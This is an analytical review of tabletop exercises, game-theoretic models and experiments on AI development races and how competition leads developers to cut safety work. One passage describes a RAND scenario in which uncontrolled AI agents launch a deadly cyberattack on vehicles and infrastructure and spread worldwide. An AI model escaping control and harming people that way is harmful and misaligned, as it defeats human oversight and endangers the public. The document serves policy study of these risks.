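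Players first had to judge whether China could do it in a year, and whether the company had built AGI or mainly wanted money. Predd and colleagues report that participants wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly for itself. To help American companies, they often suggested investment and looser energy regulation, and some proposed giving AI labs access to sensitive or even classified data.

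The players' advice depended heavily on whether they believed in a first-mover advantage, a lasting gain for whichever country develops AGI first. If a rival can copy AGI within months, China's lead would be unpleasant but temporary, and the president has time to consult. If the first country stays ahead for good, losing the race by a week might be as bad as losing it by ten years. Players who believed in this advantage wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. Their view of the advantage also affected how seriously they took options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

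A related disagreement was over whether falling behind China was a worse danger than threats to humanity. Those who thought it was recommended speeding up American AI or hindering China's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

All six groups faced the same crisis, so the scenario alone can't explain why some people wanted to race and others wanted an accord. We therefore learn more about the players from this result than we would have if everyone had raced. Their disagreement also fits the dispute over which payoffs describe the race.

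The RAND exercise doesn't prove that participants' beliefs about how long a lead would last produced their advice. Someone who already wants to outcompete China has a motive to believe that the lead will last. RAND could test this by telling half its groups that intelligence agencies expect the winner's lead to last ten years, and telling the other half that they expect it to last six months. If both halves gave the same advice, the belief would look more like a justification than a cause.

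Nobody plays China in this exercise, so players can recommend an accord without finding out whether Beijing would accept it, cheat or make a better offer.

### A cyberattack with no obvious culprit

In the four Robot Insurgency sessions, which began in spring 2025, players heard that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They didn't know who was behind it. A week later in the story, they learned that AI agents that nobody controlled had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

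In the first turn, the players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the incident an act of war and wanted to move before China could act elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks. They couldn't easily do both. An AI accident during a race might therefore start a conflict between the countries that most need to cooperate, because one of them guesses wrong about the cause. The players did find some measures that made sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

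Smith and colleagues had 50 players. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, including seven who had been senior enough to count as principals, and the other 33 were analysts at RAND or elsewhere. The groups ranged from one made up entirely of officials to one with a single official among 12 people. The researchers made small changes to the scenario and the options between sessions to sharpen the discussion.

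### Later RAND exercises

By late 2025, Girven writes, RAND had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, for a total of more than 1,400 player-hours. That works out at about 13 people per session. RAND has since run hundreds, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. Participants disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people likely to misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

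*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions with senior officials, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded the company that made it.

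This gave the officials a problem that the American scenarios lack. Acting against the company meant admitting their own mistake and damaging a national asset, and they had to rely on the company's account of how dangerous its model was. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so any influence the government had over its own company was no longer enough.

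The researchers chose the second turn, as they did in Two Moonshots. In Intelligence Rising, a competitor's careless release would have been a player's choice, and another player could have tried to talk them out of it.

### What players decide and what the organisers fix

| Exercise | What players decide | What the facilitator or dice decide | What is fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Two policy actions of any kind per turn, what to research, what to keep secret, whom to make agreements with, and whether to deploy the most advanced AI | Whether actions and research succeed, who wins US elections, and whether the final AI is safe | The four teams, the technology tree, the fast pace of progress, the victory conditions and the conditions under which everyone loses |
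| AI Futures Project exercise | What each character does, including the plans of the AI | What the AI values at the start (dice) and how the world responds to players' actions (facilitator) | The cast of characters and how quickly AI improves, taken from *AI 2027* |
| RAND's Day After AGI exercises | How to interpret the crisis and what to recommend to the president | The direction of the discussion; no dice | Both stages of the crisis, everything that rivals and companies do, and a world otherwise like today's |

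## Mathematical models of a race between developers

To model a race mathematically, researchers specify what each developer can do and what it wants, then work out which choices are consistent with every developer pursuing its own interests. In most of the models below, they look for a Nash equilibrium, where no developer gains by changing course alone. In one group of models, they instead study which habits spread when developers copy whoever is doing well.

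In most of the models, competition makes developers less careful. The models differ on whether it helps for developers to know how far along their rivals are, which matters for deciding how open AI companies should be.

### How much caution a leader can afford

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team has a capability c, which measures how good it is at building AI. It also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Caution slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level.

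Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind which team succeeds, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level below s − D. Winning this way is worth almost s − D, because that is the chance that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team is indifferent between the two when

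s − D = s(1 − e), which gives s = D/e.

In the paper's result, the leader chooses a safety level of D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1. If it were more careful, the second team would undercut it and win, and if it were less careful, it would take extra risk for no benefit.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.4 and causes a disaster 60% of the time. The second team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, but its expected payoff would be slightly less than the 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 it gets from losing. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the second team could get almost 0.4 by winning, compared with 0.3 by losing. With enmity of 1 and the same lead, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%.

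The second team never wins in this equilibrium, but the leader still cuts corners first because the second team might do so.

### The curse of too much information

To compare different states of knowledge, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from 0 to a maximum, μ. The larger μ is, the more capability matters compared with skipping precautions. At μ = 1, a team that drops every precaution gains as much as the difference between the weakest and strongest possible teams. At μ = 2, it gains half the difference.

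Their formulas give the following risks of disaster for two teams.

| Enmity | μ | Teams know nobody's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Total ignorance is the safest because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race or spoil a victory it would have had anyway. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to this state, since organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

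When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks and strong ones are more careful, so the winner can be reckless only if all the teams are weak. When every team's capability is known to all, even a very strong leader takes risks if the second team is close behind. As μ grows, close races and races between weak teams both become rarer, but close races do so more slowly. Sharing information about capabilities is therefore usually more dangerous than keeping it private.

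The third row is an exception. At enmity 0.5, a leader that knows it is ahead by 0.5 can be completely safe. When teams know only their own capability, even the strongest possible team at μ = 1 chooses a safety level of just 0.67, because its rival might be right behind it.

Adding teams raises the risk both when teams know every team's capability and when they know none, not even their own, except where the risk is zero. For example, with enmity 0.5, μ = 1 and full knowledge, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42% to 67%. But when each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can lower the risk if capability matters enough. At μ = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five, because five teams are unlikely to all be weak.

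### Adding luck

In this model the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that luck can reverse the result about openness. In their version, a state with score k₁ beats one with score k₂ with probability

exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time at m = 1, 77% at m = 6 and 98% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the leader's safety level becomes D/e again.

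In the main example, with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above 6 and safer when it is below. States that learn they are far apart in capabilities compete less, while states that learn they are close drop their precautions to get ahead. The second effect depends on a small cut in safety being likely to decide the race. When luck matters enough, cutting safety gains very little, and the first effect is stronger.

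Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say what extra effort would achieve. By 1942 the US and British governments were much surer, and American spending rose enormously. This fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have been reason enough to hurry.

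In their better example, secrecy did harm. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles without showing them. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, so the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, so a bigger lead is always safer in their model. Emery-Xu and colleagues tried a version in which the loser's tests carry some of the risk. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, and all of them take less care when enmity is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of risky military technology, also lets the state that is behind use the technology. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, it finds that a wide gap means more risk when enmity is high and less when enmity is low. Whether a bigger lead is safer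 therefore depends on what the loser can still do.

### Careless developers who get copied

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) use evolutionary game theory in *To regulate or not*. This is the study of which strategies spread in a population when players copy those who earn more, so the model doesn't assume that developers calculate an equilibrium.

The model has 100 developers, who race in pairs. A race takes a fixed number of steps. A developer playing Safe moves at speed 1 and pays for its precautions, while one playing Unsafe moves at a higher speed, v, and pays nothing. Both earn a small income each round. The first to finish wins a large prize, which the two split if they tie. A developer that always plays Unsafe has a probability p of a setback that costs it everything, and one that plays Unsafe half the time has half that probability. A developer playing Unsafe may also be found out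 in any round, and it then earns nothing for that round.

Some developers always play Safe, some always play Unsafe, and others start with Safe and then copy their opponent's last move. Sometimes a developer compares its earnings with another's and may switch to the other's strategy. With the paper's settings, it switches 50% of the time if they earn the same and 73% of the time if the other earns 10 more. Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random.

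When the race is short, the prize matters far more than the income from each round. In the paper's example, the prize is 10,000 and the race takes 100 steps, so it is worth 100 per step, while the two developers share an income of only 4 per round. Ignoring that income and the cost of precautions, a speed advantage of v = 1.5 gives these average earnings per step:

| Setback risk, p | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | What spreads |
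|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 0 | 120 | Unsafe |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 0 | 60 | Unsafe |
| 70% | 50 | 22.5 | 0 | 45 | Unsafe |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 0 | 15 | Safe |

Two thresholds explain the pattern. Two Unsafe developers finish v times sooner than two Safe ones but keep the prize only with probability 1 − p. Everyone is therefore better off playing Safe when v(1 − p) is less than 1, which means

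p > 1 − 1/v, or 33% when v = 1.5.

For Safe to spread, it has to earn more than Unsafe against an opponent who is equally likely to play either. Safe earns 50 or 0, and Unsafe earns 150(1 − p) or 75(1 − p). Comparing the totals gives

p > 1 − 1/(3v), or 78% when v = 1.5.

Between 33% and 78%, all the developers would earn more if everyone played Safe, but Unsafe spreads anyway. At 60% the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. At 70% they don't, because the best reply to a Safe opponent is also Safe, which makes mutual safety a Nash equilibrium. Two companies that trusted each other could therefore both stay Safe at 70%. In a population where developers copy successful strategies, Unsafe still takes over, because a Safe developer loses badly whenever it meets an Unsafe one.

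### Where regulation helps and where it harms

Between 33% and 78%, a rule that makes everyone play Safe raises average earnings, for example from 30 to 50 in the 60% row. Above 78%, developers play Safe without the rule. Below 33%, the rule lowers earnings. In the 20% row, everyone earns 50 when they could have earned 60.

"Harm" here means lower average earnings for the developers. Han and colleagues find the same zones when a setback also hurts the other racers, but the calculation leaves out harm to anyone outside the race. In the 20% row, two Unsafe developers together earn 20 more per step than two Safe ones. If the Unsafe pair's setbacks harm the public by more than 20 per step on average, a government would be right to require precautions. So the model doesn't justify leaving a race unregulated just because the risk to developers is low.

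The advice also changes with the length of the race. Over a million steps, the prize is worth almost nothing per step, and the income from each round matters most. In the paper's example, a Safe developer facing another Safe one earns 2 per round and spends 1 of it on precautions. If p is 40% and regulators catch careless developers in a tenth of rounds, two Unsafe developers earn about 1.2 each, while two Safe ones earn 1 each. Caution still spreads, because developers who begin with Safe and then copy their opponents do well. Han and colleagues therefore conclude that governments should encourage more risk. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that precautions take half of a careful developer's income, which seems very high.

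When more than two developers compete in each short race, the race is more likely to include a careless developer, who then wins. The middle zone therefore expands until caution never spreads by itself. This agrees with most of what Armstrong and colleagues found about adding teams, though it comes from a completely different account of how developers decide.

In Han and colleagues' model, any developer can race any other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) put about 1,000 developers in networks where each competes only with its neighbours. Arranging the developers in a grid, with four neighbours each, gave almost the same results as letting them all race each other. But careless play became much rarer, for almost all the parameter values they tried, when a few developers had many connections and most had few.

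One likely reason is that many others copy a well-connected developer, so its neighbours become as careful or careless as it is. Its earnings then fall if it is careless and rise if it is careful, which makes a careful developer more attractive to copy. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could therefore influence a whole industry through a small number of firms. This may be useful advice for regulating the thousands of companies that build products with AI, but it is less useful for the few at the frontier, which don't form a large population and may not have time for many rounds of copying.

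Fernández Domingos and Han adapt this model for human players in their paid experiment, and Pham and colleagues use the same game with language models.

### Racing at a loss

In the models so far, careless developers hope to gain from the race, but the firms modelled by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues race at an expected loss when the market is above a critical size. Dziuda, a co-author, explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026) that if other firms are racing, a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win.

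As an invented example, suppose a firm's rival is going to build AGI, with a 30% chance of a catastrophe that the firm values at −40. If the firm stays out, its expected payoff is −12. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 35%, but in the other 65% of cases it has an even chance of winning a prize worth 20, so its expected payoff is 6.5 − 14 = −7.5. The firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, which would give it a payoff of 0, but because its rival is going ahead, it joins.

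Doubling the loss from the catastrophe to 80 wouldn't keep the firm out of the race. The loss would have to exceed 130, because joining adds only five percentage points to a risk that the firm already faces. If joining added nothing to the risk, no loss would be large enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly finds that when the winner gains a large advantage, players race however large the shared catastrophe is, because the prospect of coming second removes the value of waiting.

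Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting the same total resources among more firms makes development faster and AGI more dangerous. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up development. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra resources on precautions, but once the number of firms passes a critical level, it makes AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with only two or three serious competitors.

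A firm that could convincingly commit to going slowly would cause its rivals to slow down too, and all of them might be better off. Bueno de Mesquita thinks this may be why some AI companies ask for regulation while spending billions on the race. This is plausible, though a company that wanted to keep out smaller competitors would also ask for regulation.

### Seeing a rival stop

The teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety level once, so they can't slow down later if they see a rival do so. They can learn how capable a rival is, and therefore how much of a threat it poses. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead study knowledge of whether a rival is still racing.

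In the model, two firms develop AI at the same speed, and each chooses when to stop permanently. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The risk of a disaster that ends all profits grows as the technology advances, and disappears once both firms have stopped. A firm wants to continue as long as further development would raise its profits at a faster rate than the disaster threatens to wipe them out.

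In one of their examples, two evenly matched firms gain profits at a rate of 80% per unit of development, while the disaster rate starts at 20% and reaches 80% after about 3.5 units. A firm whose rival had made no progress would stop at about 1.9 units. If the firms can see each other's progress perfectly, the race always ends between these two points. Competition still carries AI further than a single firm would take it, but neither firm goes past 3.5, because each knows that if it stops there, the other will see this and stop too.

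This reasoning fails if a firm takes too long to notice that its rival has stopped. A firm that stops first falls behind while its rival continues, and the risk of disaster continues too. Both firms racing until disaster strikes can then be an equilibrium.

The models give different results on the effect of information partly because they include different kinds of it. Learning that a rival is close behind can make a firm hurry. If firms can respond to each other in the model, a firm also has a reason to stop when it learns that its rival has stopped. Publishing capability scores and inspecting data centres to check that training has stopped could therefore have opposite effects.

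Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival might be the kind that never stops. If the firms trust each other very little, both race until disaster. If trust is moderate, faster detection of whether a rival has stopped may at first make things worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Once detection is fast enough, it is again an equilibrium for the firms to stop immediately.

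*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down, or pause and later resume, while safety research advances at a steady rate. There is a risk of disaster whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research. As an invented example, suppose profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 6% if both keep pace with safety research. Keeping pace is then better for both whenever racing carries a constant disaster risk above 4% a year.

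That isn't enough to make them do it, since each would like to pull ahead. When the danger is low, they race. At intermediate levels, both racing and keeping pace are equilibria, so the outcome depends heavily on what each firm expects the other to do. When the danger is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium. This is the opposite of the result in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, probably mainly because a firm that holds back in this model can expect its rival to hold back too. Hidden progress weakens that expectation, because a firm that can keep new capabilities secret until it deploys them can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

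### When a warning gives away progress

In all of these models, the author decides what the developers know. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) instead lets a laboratory decide whether to share what it knows. The laboratory has proof that its AI has a dangerous capability, such as finding flaws in widely used software. If it publishes a warning, defenders can fix the flaws. But dangerous capabilities are more common in advanced systems, so the warning also gives a rival evidence that the laboratory has made progress, and the rival may speed up.

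Laboratories with a valuable lead have the most to lose from giving a warning, so they keep quiet more often. The rival knows this and treats a warning as weaker evidence of progress than it otherwise would.

Ding proves that if the laboratory's only reward for speaking is a lower risk of a shared accident, voluntary warnings reduce that risk on average, even though some speed up the rival. The laboratory is harmed by being chased and by any accident, so it speaks only when the warning does enough good to outweigh both harms.

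Outside payments can undo this guarantee. Over a certain range, doubling the laboratory's total benefit from reporting doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes the rival speed up, so the rival speeds up four times as often. A government that counted only the warnings would judge its subsidy a success and miss this effect.

### What the equations leave to observation

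If teams have the goals that Armstrong and colleagues gave them and the highest score always wins, a leader who is ahead by D will choose a safety level of D/e. If the derivation is correct, evidence about OpenAI or China couldn't refute this conditional statement, but it could show that the statement doesn't apply to them.

The advice from these models often depends on numbers that nobody has measured. With a speed advantage of 1.5, Han and colleagues would have a government require precautions at a setback risk of 40% but leave developers alone at 30%. Emery-Xu and colleagues would favour openness at a decisiveness of 5 and private knowledge at 7, and it's hard to see how anyone could distinguish those two values in a real race.

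The models also assume that precautions slow a developer down or take resources away from speed, which largely explains why competition reduces safety in nearly all of them. But if some safety work also makes a product more reliable and easier to sell, a company might do more of it under pressure from rivals. Which kinds of safety work have this effect depends on engineering and customers.

Finally, researchers need to test whether people choose as the models assume. In Armstrong's model, the leading developer works out exactly how far its rival would cut safety and stops there. A frightened chief executive might cut safety much further, or might refuse to cut it at all and lose.

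## Racing and cutting safety work

Most of the models predict that competition makes developers less careful, if developers make choices the way the models assume. Intelligence Rising and the paid experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han put people in the developers' position, and players in both raced and took avoidable risks. But the experiment's evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than its title suggests.

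### How races start in Intelligence Rising

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that a race almost always develops between the companies in Intelligence Rising when they do all their research in public. The companies recruit researchers, poach each other's staff and favour projects that will speed up their later research. A lead can therefore grow, because a company with more researchers reaches the next technology sooner, and that technology may attract more researchers. This gives a team that sees its rival pull ahead in the first turn a good reason to respond in the second.

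Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report how often companies race when they keep their research secret, so openness might cause racing, as some of the models would predict, or it might only make racing easier to see.

In most games, at least one state joins the race indirectly by backing a company with money, contracts or a formal partnership. This seems to come naturally to people playing the US government, who tend to focus on competing with China while their companies focus on building AI quickly. In a large minority of games, the US and China race each other directly, often after taking over a company. When both governments intervene little, American companies are more likely to finish first, often without addressing safety.

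The rules encourage some of this, since companies advance quickly unless a government acts early. They explain less of what players did about safety, because every team could put research capacity into it from the start.

### Safety at the last minute

In these games, companies trying to build radically transformative AI typically spent most of their research capacity on reaching the next level of the technology tree. As they neared the top, they hurried to research the safety technologies they had skipped and urged other teams to do the same. Some tried to get governments to fund or organise the work so that they wouldn't have to bear the cost alone.

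Suppose two companies each have ten units of research capacity, and one spends three of them on safety and publishes the results. Both companies' systems become safer, but only the first company slows down. Each would therefore prefer that the other company or a government do the work. Gruetzemacher and colleagues accept that some developers may take advantage of others' safety research, but still think it is important that somebody devotes resources to it.

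Leaving safety work until the end also makes it harder to share. A company may have kept its safety research secret because publishing it would reveal how to build more capable AI. Other companies may have missed the research that was public, may lack the skill to use it, or may not have time to adapt it to a system it wasn't designed for. The facilitators came to think that developers will probably reach the final stage with very different levels of safety, and that they can't wait until then to coordinate.

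The company teams spent a lot of time persuading governments, sometimes including the other side's, that safety mattered, then cut corners on it near the end. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this hypocritical, and in some games it surely was, but a player could do both sincerely. A company that cares about safety but expects to lose the race if it is the only one doing safety work has good reason to lobby for a rule that requires it of everyone, and to keep racing until that rule takes effect.

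Players generally portrayed companies as less responsible than either government. The Chinese government's players took safety at least as seriously as the Americans did. In some games, though, a government took strong action on AI safety early on and then moved to other goals. In the first turn or two, players mostly discussed privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms. They turned to catastrophe later, when there was less time to prevent it.

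In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety, sometimes starting halfway through. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that this may reflect players' own opinions or a cynical attempt to gain soft power. These teams often made the ending safer but couldn't guarantee a good one.

### Nobody waited

The strongest finding about safety comes from the last decision in the game, whether to deploy radically transformative AI. Facilitators almost always offered the option to wait, but no team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns. Many of these players knew the arguments about AI risk before they arrived, and some had made them an hour or two earlier.

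Players sometimes agreed to pause before anyone had such a system, and those games often went better, but no team that had the finished system held it back.

This result, like most of the others, depends on the facilitators' memories. It is probably more reliable than a statement about what happened "in most games", because a team that gave up victory for safety would have been hard to forget.

Waiting could have helped even if a rival was going to deploy anyway. In the earlier example, where each system has an 80% chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 64% if two teams deploy and 80% if only one does, but in the second case the rival succeeds alone. Deploying makes sense only for a player who thinks a shared success is more than 25% better than a rival's success. A patriotic player might well think so, but other players may not have made this calculation.

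There are also less worrying explanations. After four hours of play, a team that waits may go home without finding out whether its AI was safe, and rolling the dice is more fun. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also don't report how likely the teams thought an accident was, which matters because accepting a 2% risk is a different decision from accepting a 40% risk.

Boredom or curiosity may explain why teams never waited. The organisers could test this by telling half the groups that play will continue for two more turns after the first deployment. If the teams in those groups still never waited, both would be poor explanations.

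### The rules of the paid race

The game that Fernández Domingos and Han designed is much simpler, so its incentives are easier to calculate. In each round, the two players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, which moves their companies one step or one and a half. Each player also earns points that depend on both choices:

| The player chooses | If the rival chooses Safe | If the rival chooses Unsafe |
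|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

These numbers come from dividing 4 points between the players in proportion to their speed, then charging a Safe player 1 point for precautions. If one player chooses Safe and the other Unsafe, the Safe player receives 1.6 points and keeps 0.6 after the charge, while the Unsafe player receives 2.4. A player earns 1.4 points more in that round by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival does. At £2 per 100 points, that is slightly less than 3 pence.

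The race ends at random after at least five rounds. The player who is further ahead then gets a much larger prize of 100 points, or both get 50 if they are level.

The winner of the race risks a setback that wipes out all her earnings from it. The chance of a setback is a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game, multiplied by the share of rounds in which she chose Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in three rounds out of nine has a 20% chance of a setback. If the players tie, each faces a risk based on her own choices. A player who loses the race faces no such risk and keeps what she earned in each round, however often she chose Unsafe.

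After each round, each player sees the other's choice and both players' progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

### What a clever player would do

The table gives a player's average earnings, in points, for several ways of playing a nine-round race.

| The rival | The player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
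| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe | Unsafe once, then Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Unsafe | Safe once, then Unsafe | 17 | 17 | 17 |

For example, a player who always chooses Unsafe against an always-Safe rival collects 9 × 2.4 = 21.6 points during the race and wins the prize of 100. She keeps the total of 121.6 with a probability of 90%, 40% or 10%, which gives the expected payoffs of 109, 49 and 12 in the second row.

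If players could choose only between always Safe and always Unsafe, the better choice against a Safe rival would depend on the maximum risk. Unsafe would earn more points than Safe at 10%, but not at 60% or 90%. At those two higher levels, two players who trusted each other could both stay Safe, because neither would gain by switching to always Unsafe. Against an Unsafe rival, Unsafe would earn more than Safe at every level, though at 90% the margin is only 7 points to 5.

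But the answer changes because players choose again in every round. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move is enough to win by half a step. That move carries very little risk, so it earns about 100 points even when the maximum risk is 90%. Always playing Safe is therefore easy to exploit, and Fernández Domingos and Han find that it is never an equilibrium in their game once players can use strategies that respond to the rival.

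The last row shows a stranger result. Against a rival who always plays Unsafe, a player can choose Safe once and Unsafe from then on. She stays half a step behind and loses the prize, but because she loses, she never faces a setback. At a maximum risk of 90%, this earns her more than twice as much as drawing level with her rival.

### What 338 people did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time, and 27 failed a test of the rules five times. The main analysis covers 338 people with an average age of about 28, of whom 44% were South African and 11% Polish.

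Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. This measured how much risk they liked to take. The researchers had predicted that these choices would be related to Unsafe play.

The data didn't support this prediction, or the main one about maximum risk. From the second round onwards, participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both the 60% and the 90% versions. In the 90% version, a winner who played like the average participant had about an even chance of losing everything. People who picked riskier gambles chose Unsafe slightly less often, though the difference could easily be chance.

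After seeing these results, the researchers added the version with a maximum risk of 10%, in which participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other two versions is statistically significant in a simple comparison of individuals, but not in the fuller analysis, which accounts for paired players affecting each other and for differences such as nationality. Nationality is a concern because the researchers ran the three versions on different dates and got different groups of people. South Africans made up 69% of participants in the 10% version, 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version.

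The lack of response to risk also fits the theory poorly. The evolutionary model that Fernández Domingos and Han adapted predicts that Unsafe play almost disappears at a maximum risk of 90% if players have a strong tendency to copy those who earn more. To match what people did, the researchers had to make copying so weak that earnings hardly guided players' choices. A player would adopt the strategy of someone earning 10 points more only 52.5% of the time, compared with 73% in the settings that Han and colleagues used in 2019.

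### Following a reckless rival

In the main analysis, the rival's previous move was the best predictor of a player's next move. A player who would choose Unsafe half the time after the rival played Safe would choose it about 70% of the time after the rival played Unsafe. Players who opened with Unsafe also tended to choose it somewhat more often later.

Like the claim in the paper's title, this result comes from later exploration of the data. It is also weaker in the statistical model that the researchers had planned in advance, which allows some pairs to be generally more reckless than others. There it has a p-value of 0.057. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect, and researchers conventionally want it below 0.05.)

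The planned model may miss some of the imitation it is meant to detect, because it controls for general differences between pairs. Two strangers matched online have little reason to be similar before they start, so if some pairs end up more reckless than others, the players may have copied each other early on.

Imitation would also be consistent with experiments where people play a prisoner's dilemma many times, in which copying the other player's last move is one of the most common strategies. But as Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge, each choice depends on everything that has happened so far, so the association doesn't prove that one Unsafe move causes the next. A computer-controlled rival that played Unsafe in randomly selected rounds would provide a cleaner test.

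### Does falling behind make people reckless?

The claim in the title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, has less support. Players who were further behind chose Unsafe more often, but the p-value is 0.048 in one version of the analysis and 0.113 in another that leaves out the player's first-round choice. Both figures apply only after a round in which both players chose Safe. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with those in front slightly more likely to choose it again.

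The effect of position is hard to measure in this race because a player's position depends on how often they have played Unsafe. Everyone advances one step per round, plus half a step for each Unsafe move, so whoever is ahead has chosen Unsafe more often. The reported finding that winners tended to play Unsafe more than losers follows from these rules, which make it true of every race that doesn't end in a tie.

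Players who prefer Unsafe will therefore tend to be ahead and keep playing Unsafe. This could hide a real tendency among other players to panic when they fall behind, so the claim in the paper's title may still be right.

If players who are behind do choose Unsafe more often, fear is only one possible reason. Someone who expects to lose gains 1.4 points from each Unsafe move and takes no risk, because only a winner can suffer a setback. Someone already sure of winning at a maximum risk of 60% gains the same 1.4 points but loses about 7 on average from the higher chance of a setback. Players who understood the rules would therefore behave as the title describes even if they felt no emotion.

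Fernández Domingos and Han asked participants afterwards to explain their choices in their own words and say whether the rival had affected them. The paper doesn't report the answers, which would be the most direct evidence available about whether people were afraid of falling behind.

### Races with a random head start

Economists have long used experiments to study patent races, in which two players invest in research and the first to finish wins a prize. Some experiments give one player a head start, which avoids the problem of players choosing their own position in the race.

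In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) had 94 people in a Montreal laboratory play ten races each. In every round, players invested 0, 1 or 2 units of effort, and 2 units cost four times as much as 1. If both invested, each also gained some knowledge from the other. The first to collect 16 points of knowledge won. In some races the players started level, and in others one started two or four points ahead.

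Players invested most when they were level. In the longer races, they averaged 1.65 units per round when level, 1.47 when ahead and 0.84 when behind. Falling behind mostly discouraged them, and those who started ahead won about 95% of the time.

In Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014), *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, pairs of players in Zurich invested to move up a technology ladder. The player on the higher rung earned 200 points per period and the one below earned nothing. Players on the same rung split the 200 points in one version of the game and got nothing in the other, which represented fierce competition.

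Fierce competition made tied players invest 35% more when they expected a long game and 28% more when they expected a short one. It made players who were behind invest less, which was sensible because catching up would only have produced a tie, and ties were worth nothing under fierce competition.

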